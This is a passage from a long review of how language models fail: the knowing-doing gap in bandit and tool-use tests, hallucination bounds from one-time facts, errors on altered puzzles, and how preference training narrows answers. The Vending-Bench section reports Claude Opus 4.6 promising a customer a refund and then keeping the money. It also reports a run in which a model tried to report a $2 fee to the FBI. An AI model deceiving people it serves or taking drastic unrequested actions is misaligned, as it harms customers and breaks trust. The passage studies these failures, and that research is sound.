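All of the 58% must have been failures to try a new button. Once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best button overall, so the researchers would have counted pressing it as correct. Poor calculation can't explain these mistakes, because the rule required no arithmetic at these steps, only pressing an untried button. When the model had to try every button once at the start of a game, it did almost as well as UCB.

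Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights, with the buttons' payouts as the reward. Both models came closer to the best possible play. In games with ten buttons, the smaller model tried about 40% of the buttons before training, and training raised that share by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for pressing an untried button raised it to about 70%. The researchers describe this as narrowing the gap between knowing and doing. That seems likely, but they measured the gap directly only in the 27-billion-weight model, which they didn't train.

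Smaller models may fail earlier, when identifying the best option. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three options. Qwen2.5-7B identified the best one at only 13.7% of steps and then chose it in 41.6% of those cases.

### The coin test

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. They made the request 200 times, each in a new conversation, and the model answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

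Repeating those figures is weak evidence of knowledge, because they were in the prompt. A test with 100 opinion-poll questions provides better evidence, because the model had to estimate the results itself. When GPT-4o estimated how Americans had answered, about 22% of the answers would have had to change to match the real poll. When it answered as 100 simulated respondents, one at a time, the figure was 46%. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) likewise found that a model could identify which probabilities were unlikely to have produced a set of coin flips, although the model's own flips favoured one side.

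A model has no record of its answers in other conversations, so it can give A 70% of the time only if its probability for A is close to 0.7. On some of Jang and colleagues' targets, GPT-4o's most likely answer was over a million times as likely as the next one, a gap of more than 14 nats. Getting a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

How closely a model follows stated odds depends heavily on the format of its answer. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the odds of a biased coin. The models' probabilities for a single flip were far from those odds, but when the models wrote 30 flips in one reply, the share of heads was much closer. A model writing a sequence of flips can take its earlier flips into account.

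Post-training can also increase the error. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to follow requests. On a 70/30 target, the base version of Mistral 7B came within 3 percentage points, while the tuned version was 30 points off. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on this target, but all three tuned models did worse than their base models on average across five targets. In OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage, the average error rose from 24% in the base model to 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after preference training and 44% after reinforcement learning.

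More training of any kind might have caused this, so the researchers also tested a Qwen model trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code. Its average error was 17%, compared with 20% for the original base model and 54% for the instruction-tuned one. This is strong evidence that most of the failure in the coin test comes from post-training rather than from learning to predict text. Post-training doesn't explain every failure, because the base models also did badly on harder targets with five options. A tuned model's behaviour makes some sense, since most people who ask a question want the best answer rather than a random draw from the plausible ones.

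People are also poor at picking at random. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people also favour 7 when they try to pick a random number, and expect random sequences to contain fewer repeats than they do. GPT-4o favours 7 more strongly, picking it in 97% of trials when Jang and colleagues asked for a random number from 1 to 10.

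### Defining a concept and misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when producing an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time when changing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote words that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified them as not rhyming.

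The models also had to judge whether something was an example of the concept. The paper reports a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 on this task. Random guessing would score 1 on this scale, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time, not 55%.

A model that learns from descriptions should show roughly this pattern. The corpus probably contains thousands of definitions of a haiku in almost the same words, so the model can give a good definition by matching those texts. To write a haiku that meets a new set of conditions, it has to produce a text that isn't in the corpus.

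Mancoridis and colleagues go further and argue that the models' errors are unlike any a person would make, since a person who can define a concept can also use it. Their main experiment assumes this without testing any people. Many teachers would probably disagree, because students often recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to spot an example of it. Some of the answers used to grade the models are also debatable. The psychology examples, for instance, were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which biases the posts showed.

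### Knowing and acting in the agents of 2026

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested whether agents use tools, such as a weather service, only when a task requires them. They asked each model which tools a task needed, then separately let it carry out the task. On tasks that needed tools, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B named the right tools but didn't use the right ones in 43.9% of cases. In 1.3% of cases, it used the right tools but didn't name the right ones. The gap between these rates was 42.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for the version that reasons at length before it acts.

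Those figures are correct, but they don't show that reasoning closes the gap in general. The table gives the share of tasks in which a model named the right tools and then used the wrong ones, including too many or none:

| Model | Tools needed | Tools needed for part of the task | No tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary | 43.9% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 4.3% | 4.2% | 19.9% |
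| Qwen3.5-397B, ordinary | 8.4% | 12.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 6.8% | 12.2% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 45.5% | 33.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 20.7% | 73.6% | 38.9% |

The newer Qwen model rarely made this mistake on tasks that needed tools, even without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 often made it despite reasoning, perhaps because its developers had given it little training in calling tools. A low figure can also mean that a model rarely named the right tools, as with the ordinary Qwen3-235B on tasks that needed no tools.

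Using a tool unnecessarily isn't always a failure. On 42% of the tasks that needed no tools, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged that it needed none but used one anyway. It still solved 96% of all the tasks that needed no tools, compared with 61% for GPT-5, which used fewer tools.

Models also answer questions that they can recognise as faulty. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected flawed science questions, including one that says Jake has 561 club cards from a set of 543. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the questions had a problem, it identified a problem in 88.1% of them. When they asked only for an answer, it objected to just 34.9%, and it calculated an answer of 93 to the club card question. The first figure probably overstates GPT-4's ability to detect flaws, since every question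 in the test was flawed and a model that always objected would have scored 100%.

Ahn and colleagues attribute the problem to models writing one token at a time, which mixes deciding whether to answer with answering. They also found that models tend to produce something that looks helpful, which post-training usually rewards. Training a Qwen model on its own judgements and answers, so that it first decided whether to answer, greatly reduced the problem. The model needed no outside knowledge about the flaws, so at least part of the problem was when it used the knowledge it already had.

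In medicine, the gap accounts for a fairly small share of errors. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care. In 3% to 9% of cases, a model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but didn't give it as the final answer. In 42.1% of cases, none of the nine models got the right answer. A model can mention a step without knowing that it is correct, so the 3% to 9% figure may overstate the gap.

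Making models more decisive doesn't seem to be enough, so excessive caution probably isn't the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that the two most decisive models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the others without scoring higher overall. In many of these cases, the right decision was to ask for a missing test result.

Other studies try to find where models go wrong. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models earned less in games than they would have by responding optimally to their own beliefs, including ones they had stated. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out their stated decisions, but that these decisions often didn't follow from their reasoning. Gemma's choice of the green button fits both findings. It pressed the button it had announced, but it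 had made its error one sentence earlier, when it set aside the infinite scores.

Writing out the reasoning can still help. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* estimated a model's beliefs about its position on a grid from its activations, and its preferences among positions from its moves. It then used those estimates to calculate how much worse each move was than the best one. This loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The researchers caution that this doesn't identify the cause of any particular failure.

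### Running a shop

In longer tasks, it is harder to tell whether an agent lacks knowledge or fails to use it. A shopkeeper who runs out of stock may not have noticed that demand had risen, or may have noticed and still ordered too little. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) separates the two by comparing an agent with a program that has almost exactly the same information and draws the correct statistical conclusions from it.

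In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's account, *Project Vend*, the shop lost money. The model passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the model agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

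Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. In a second phase, which the company described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools and had to follow set procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop largely stopped losing money, though staff could still talk the model into bad deals. Because the models, tools and procedures all changed, it is unclear from the trial how much each contributed.

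Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench*, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months. In the original 2025 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but some runs collapsed. In one, the model wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, later decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. The collapses didn't tend to happen when the model's context filled up, which is evidence that they weren't caused by a simple shortage of memory.

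Later models did much better on a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6, which was instructed to make as much money as possible, also broke a promise it could have kept. It told a customer it would issue a refund, then reasoned that it could save money by not paying, and kept the money.

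### Whether learning from descriptions is the cause

If web text often explains UCB but seldom shows someone using it step by step, next-token training should make a model better at explaining UCB than at using it. In the most direct test, Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model on 32,000 games in which UCB had made the choices. The model then did about as well as UCB, whether or not the records included the calculations. Copying was therefore enough once the records showed the method in use, which supports the idea that ordinary text lacks such records. However, so much practice at one game might have helped even if the original problem had a different cause.

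Memory is a better explanation for some other failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that can write a correct program for a task but make mistakes when they work through its steps themselves. Running the program on a computer avoids these mistakes, which suggests that the method was right and the model lost track while applying it. But memory can't explain why Gemma didn't choose a button whose infinite score it had just written down.

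Post-training may have contributed to Gemma's choices, as it did to the failures in the coin test. Schmied and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't rule this out. Researchers could help separate the two causes by running the button game on a base model and on each later stage of the same model, as Jang and colleagues did with their targets.

People also have a gap between knowing and doing, even though they learn from more than text. *The Knowing-Doing Gap*, a 2000 book by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton, describes companies whose managers know what to do and don't do it, despite years of practice as well as advice. People who can explain the value of trying new things also go back to the same restaurant, and many of them write about it, so a model that sticks with the green button may partly be reproducing a human habit.

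## Errors on rare facts and unusual problems

Some of a model's errors occur because the typical text is not the correct one, rather than because the model fails to use what it has learned. If a fact appears in the corpus once or not at all, the model can only produce something that looks like the fact. If a question closely resembles a famous one, the model may give the famous answer even though a changed detail makes that answer wrong.

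### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a lower limit on how often some models must produce them. They give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a model that writes such posts from scratch will nearly always write false ones, because nobody can work out what a stranger ate for lunch from what other people ate.

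Suppose a corpus consists of 10,000 posts about lunches, and 2,000 of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. A post picked at random from the corpus then has a 20% chance of reporting a lunch that none of the other 9,999 mentions. The next post written is in almost the same position, so the probability that it reports a lunch missing from the corpus is also about 20%. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Alan Turing had the idea of estimating it from the items that appear exactly once, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

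A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. A model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear about that often in its source. Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration because any mismatch raises the loss, which is also why the probability of "warm" settled at 0.7.

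A model that only repeated posts from its corpus would give the lunches in those posts a total probability of 100%. It would not be calibrated, because those lunches make up only about 80% of what people post. A calibrated model gives them about 80% and has to spread the other 20% over lunches that were not in its corpus. A few of these are real, but for each real one there may be millions of equally plausible combinations of person, dish, restaurant and day that never happened, and the corpus gives no way to distinguish the real lunches from the false ones. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements, so about one in five of the model's posts is a hallucination.

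The exact result allows some margin. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ one-time share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

where n is the number of posts. For 10,000 posts the last term is 0.07. If the model is perfectly calibrated and false lunches vastly outnumber true ones, the formula then guarantees a rate of 13%, not 20%. With a million posts and the same one-time share, it guarantees 19.3%.

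The proof assumes that the posts are independent, that each contains at most one fact, that all of them are true and that the model writes without a prompt. These assumptions don't hold in practice, but the differences would often add errors, since real corpora contain falsehoods and users ask about things that people rarely write about. The assumption that the facts are arbitrary matters more. If a corpus shows where people work, and most people eat near their office, some unseen lunches are much likelier than others. The proof still works with some patterns of this kind, but the limit becomes weaker. The result doesn't depend on the model's internal design or on the fact that it writes one token at a time.

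Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The earlier formula could not show this, because each person has only 364 wrong birthdays, which makes its third term 300/364, or 0.82. The corresponding term in the new version is 2/364. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season.

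### Changing the share of one-time facts

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship between one-time facts and errors by controlling how often facts repeated in the training data. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models on 10,000 film entries, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated entries that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which may be why the share of false entries stayed well below the share of one-time facts.

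Missing facts probably don't account for all of these errors. The models generated each item from only the one before it, so a film's year was based on its genre alone. Models that used earlier items as well made fewer errors, though Miao and Kearns found the same overall pattern in them.

The formula also implies that a model can hallucinate less by being less calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by fine-tuning small language models on invented biographies and repeating some of them, which made the models overconfident about the repeated ones. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut T5-Small's hallucinations by about 40%, with little change in its accuracy on direct questions. This is surprising because developers normally remove duplicates from a corpus. However, the same repetition increased hallucinations in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design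 to today's chatbots. Their hallucinations fell, by 8% to 10%, only when the repetition came at the start. The experiment is good evidence that repetition affects hallucination, but it doesn't yet provide a reliable way to reduce it.

### Facts that follow a rule

One can know that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it, because other comparisons of numbers show the rule. Kalai and Vempala's result does not cover facts of this kind, and they see no statistical reason why a model should get them wrong. The result also doesn't explain why models invent references. Most papers are listed in several bibliographies, indexes and CVs, so their titles rarely appear only once in the training data. Models may invent references because they lack room to store all the titles. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama 4 model for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and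 all three invented a title and gave the wrong year.

Counting letters is a clearer case. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. Models receive words as tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than as letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly found one D. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a similar improvement across six newer models, whose combined accuracy on letter counting rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with extensive reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes with or without reasoning. Reasoning can therefore nearly eliminate counting errors without supplying new facts, but it could not do the same for errors about a stranger's birthday.

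Models still fail on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time. The best score in December 2026 was 92.4%. Missing facts are unlikely to explain much of the remaining 7.6%.

### Why models guess

A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know". Such a program would not be calibrated, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. In their view, hallucinations are inevitable only in base models, and post-training could remove many of them.

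"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' continued guessing to the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

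Their remedy is to announce a penalty in the instructions. If a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a wrong answer should cost nine points. With a probability c of being right, the average score for answering is

c − 9(1 − c) = 10c − 9

which is above zero only when c is above 0.9. For a general threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t).

The argument is convincing about what these tests reward, but less so about why a particular model guesses, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to see how much their behaviour changed. Preference training might also encourage guessing, if raters prefer a specific answer, such as a date, to an admission of ignorance.

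### Current error rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. In the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

That 4% is a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. As arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains, the rate measures how often the model guessed on those questions instead of declining. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 10 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only one in nine of its answers is wrong.

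In June 2026 the rate was 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such large differences probably don't come from the missing mass, since these companies presumably train on much of the same web text. Developers' choices in post-training are a better explanation. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, which it could achieve by declining nearly every question it would have got wrong.

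Search tools also help, because a fact that was rare or absent in the training corpus may be on a web page that the model can open. But search can't find what nobody wrote down, and when it fails, ordinary tests still reward guessing. *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, mentions a February 2026 study in which even the best model hallucinated at an average rate of 30.2% with web search switched on. The article doesn't name the study or explain how the study counted errors, so the figure shows at most that much of the problem remains even with search.

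### When the right answer is an improbable text

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2023) found that the language models of the time made more errors when the correct answer was an improbable sequence of words, even in tasks where that should make no difference. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding it takes only counting. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

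GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times as common in web text as ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is how people convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

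Bayes' rule may explain why this happens. Suppose a model's slightly unreliable decoding of a cipher favours the correct message over a rival by 20 to 1, but the rival is 100 times as probable in ordinary text. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong message. Weighing the evidence this way is sensible when reading smudged handwriting. With a cipher, however, careful decoding could determine the message, so the probability of each message in ordinary text causes errors only because the model's decoding is unreliable.

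If that is right, models that calculate better should depend less on how probable the answer is, but the evidence is mixed. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable, a gap no smaller than GPT-4's.

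The model o1-preview had far less trouble with uncommon tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used many more tokens for second letters. The difference in accuracy reappeared on harder tasks. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

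OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, and its successors are much stronger. More recent research has found related effects, though not on the same tests. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models could recognise grammatical sentences that contained rare words. For one type of passive sentence, the average accuracy of seven base models fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest, but for some other constructions it hardly changed. The paper cautions against reading the drops as a simple loss of grammatical knowledge, because models also have less information about which constructions rare words allow. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested shift ciphers again and found that better instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, but it used mainly older models.

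### A car or a goat

In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two containing goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. The first choice is right only a third of the time, so switching wins the car two thirds of the time. People have explained this so often that "switch" is by far the most common answer.

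In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. The contestant chooses box A, the host opens box C to reveal a goat, and the question is whether the contestant should switch. All 20 models recommended switching to box B to win the car. A few mentioned the apocalypse, mostly to add that the logic still applied. Collins and Thorne also asked people, and all ten whose replies they kept considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

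A contestant who wants a goat has a two-thirds chance of finding one in box A and a one-third chance in box B. The open box C certainly contains one, and one person sensibly proposed taking it. Others made mistakes, including two who thought the odds between the closed boxes were even. The people therefore differed from the models in asking what the contestant would want, not in being better at probability.

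The sample was small, but chance is a poor explanation for the result. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and excluded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the solution to the original puzzle. Even if none of those four had thought of the goat, 10 of 14 people would have, compared with 0 of 20 models. If people and models were equally likely to think of it, and the answers were independent, a split this lopsided would happen only about once in 130,000 times. The models' answers were not really independent, though, since six came from versions of ChatGPT and four from versions of Gemini.

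A bigger problem is that the people and the models got different tests. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking about the apocalypse version, but gave the models only the second version. People who hear a puzzle again with one detail added will assume that the detail matters, as Grice's account of conversation would predict. The question is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the contestant wants, and calling it the Monty Hall game suggests that the car is still the prize. "Switch" is correct on that reading. No model gave the best answer, which would have covered both possibilities.

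Collins and Thorne conclude that models handle a new variation on a puzzle only after people have written about it. They cite Colin Fraser's 2023 version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the doors are made of glass, so the contestant can see the car. ChatGPT at first still recommended switching, and later versions got it right, presumably after people had discussed the puzzle online. But Collins then tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly, although it is very unlikely that anyone had published that version. Collins and Thorne admit that this success puzzles them, and it counts against their explanation.

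The models Collins and Thorne tested are now old. Asking current models the same question would not show much, because they may have learned the answer from discussion of the paper, as Collins and Thorne expected to happen within a year or two. A fair retest needs a twist that nobody has published.

In two other examples they discuss, both from Nikhil Anand, GPT-4o gave the standard answer to a well-known problem even though the question was unambiguously different. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a box with a radioactive substance may be alive or dead. Anand told GPT-4o that the cat was dead when it went into the box and asked for the probability that it was alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%. Anand also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that holds them both, and GPT-4o proposed several trips, as in the old puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

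A perfect predictor would use the word "dead" to rule out the usual answer. But the corpus contains many discussions of the ordinary cat problem and hardly any of the version with a dead cat, so ignoring the word would have increased a model's training loss very little.

### Walking to the car wash

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a more recent example that doesn't depend on a famous puzzle. Someone on the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

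*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models preferred "walk" to "drive" in answer to the car-wash question and two similar questions. Six of the models preferred "walk" for every wording of the car-wash question, and together they got 9 of 108 prompts right across the three questions. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

The researchers then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is a reasonable choice. In both cases, the preference for walking fell with distance along a curve of the same shape. The need to bring the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. The models treated that need as one consideration among several, and a short distance outweighed it. If they had treated it as a requirement, they would have chosen to drive at any distance. The researchers measured the preference from the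 probabilities of the two words immediately after the question, so the test provides little evidence about models that reason before answering.

As with the knowing-doing gap, at least one model could give the right answer, but whether it did depended on the surrounding text. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials with a short prompt that gave its reasoning a fixed structure. When the researchers put the same instructions inside two longer prompts, it did so in 0% and 30% of trials.

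By then the question was well known, with 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. If human discussion were enough to teach models the answer, they should soon have learned it. In the May 2026 blog post *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks reported that most models still failed. In July 2026, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* also showed Gemini and DeepSeek recommending a walk. This is only weak evidence against Collins and Thorne, because these models may have finished training before the discussion began.

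People also miss decisive details. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday cause-and-effect problems so that the correct answer changed, then gave the problems to people and to 46 open models. The changes led both to make similar mistakes. In one problem the soup should have got colder, but neither people nor models tended to say so. The ten people who thought of the goat may therefore make human reasoning look more attentive to detail than it usually is, especially since Collins and Thorne had just shown them the version without the apocalypse.

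## How training narrows the range of answers

A model that matched its corpus exactly would produce text as varied as the corpus, but chatbots' answers vary much less. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives three stories that a chatbot wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold.

Some narrowing can happen even if the model's probabilities are accurate. In the dough example, two writers picked at random from the 100 agree 58% of the time, but two picked from the home cooks, nearly all of whom wrote "warm", agree about 90% of the time. Likewise, if every chat prompt leads a model to write as a helpful assistant, its answers will be more alike than the corpus as a whole. Any further narrowing has to come from a poor fit to the corpus or from later training with a different objective.

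### A taste for familiar wording

Preference training steers a model toward text that raters like. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour typical text even when it is no better than the alternative, and call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people come to like what they encounter often, and that they tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating, and calculated how probable a base model found each answer. They then fitted the formula

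r(y) = true quality of y + α ln P₀(y)

where y is an answer, r(y) is the reward that reflects the raters' preferences, P₀(y) is the base model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the bias. If raters didn't care about typicality, α would be close to zero. It was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07.

This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to favour it. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably more predictable on average, so part of α may reflect real differences in helpfulness.

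The consequence for the model follows from the goal of preference training. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this stage:

Σ P(y) r(y) − β Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / P₀(y)]

P(y) is now the trained model's probability for an answer, and P₀ is the reference model's. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds them together. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works out the best solution step by step. Differentiating with respect to each P(y), under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, and setting the result to zero gives

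ln P(y) = ln P₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Raising e to the power of both sides shows that P(y) is proportional to P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Training therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with that answer's reward.

Many jokes about coffee are about equally good. Among such answers, true quality contributes the same factor to each and drops out. The typicality term contributes e^(α ln P₀(y)/β), which equals P₀(y)^(α/β), so

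P(y) ∝ P₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

Any bias above zero makes the exponent greater than 1. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Cubing these gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that two users get the same joke rises from 38% to 64%. The effect is like sampling whole answers at a temperature of one third, except that it is part of the model's weights.

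The exponent of 3 is only an illustration, and the measured α can't be used directly in the formula. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so the α in the derivation would be about 0.006. With β at 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, which is hardly noticeable. With β at 0.001, it would be about 6.7. How much typicality bias matters depends heavily on how close developers keep the model to its reference model.

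### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that needs no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. They reason that if a model gives the most typical reply, a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, but a request for a range of jokes gets a range. The method relies on the same ability to describe a distribution that GPT-4o showed when it described a 70/30 split it couldn't produce over separate conversations. From the words "Without a goodbye", the method produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

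In creative writing, the method raised a computer measure of variety in meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

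For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities seem to have helped more with poems and stories.

Asking the model to give a probability for each answer did not help in a test with simple questions that have many right answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, with up to 100 answers, covered 89% of the right answers with a small Llama model and 78% with GPT-4o, while a plain request for all the answers covered 92% and 93%. Asking for many answers in one reply is therefore the better-supported part of the advice. It may not always be enough, though. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts and sampling didn't restore variety in book reviews and code.

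### Rewards and the reference model

Training with rewards can narrow a model's answers even if no rater has a taste for the familiar. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same solution and compare two answers, a and b:

P(a)/P(b) = P₀(a)/P₀(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

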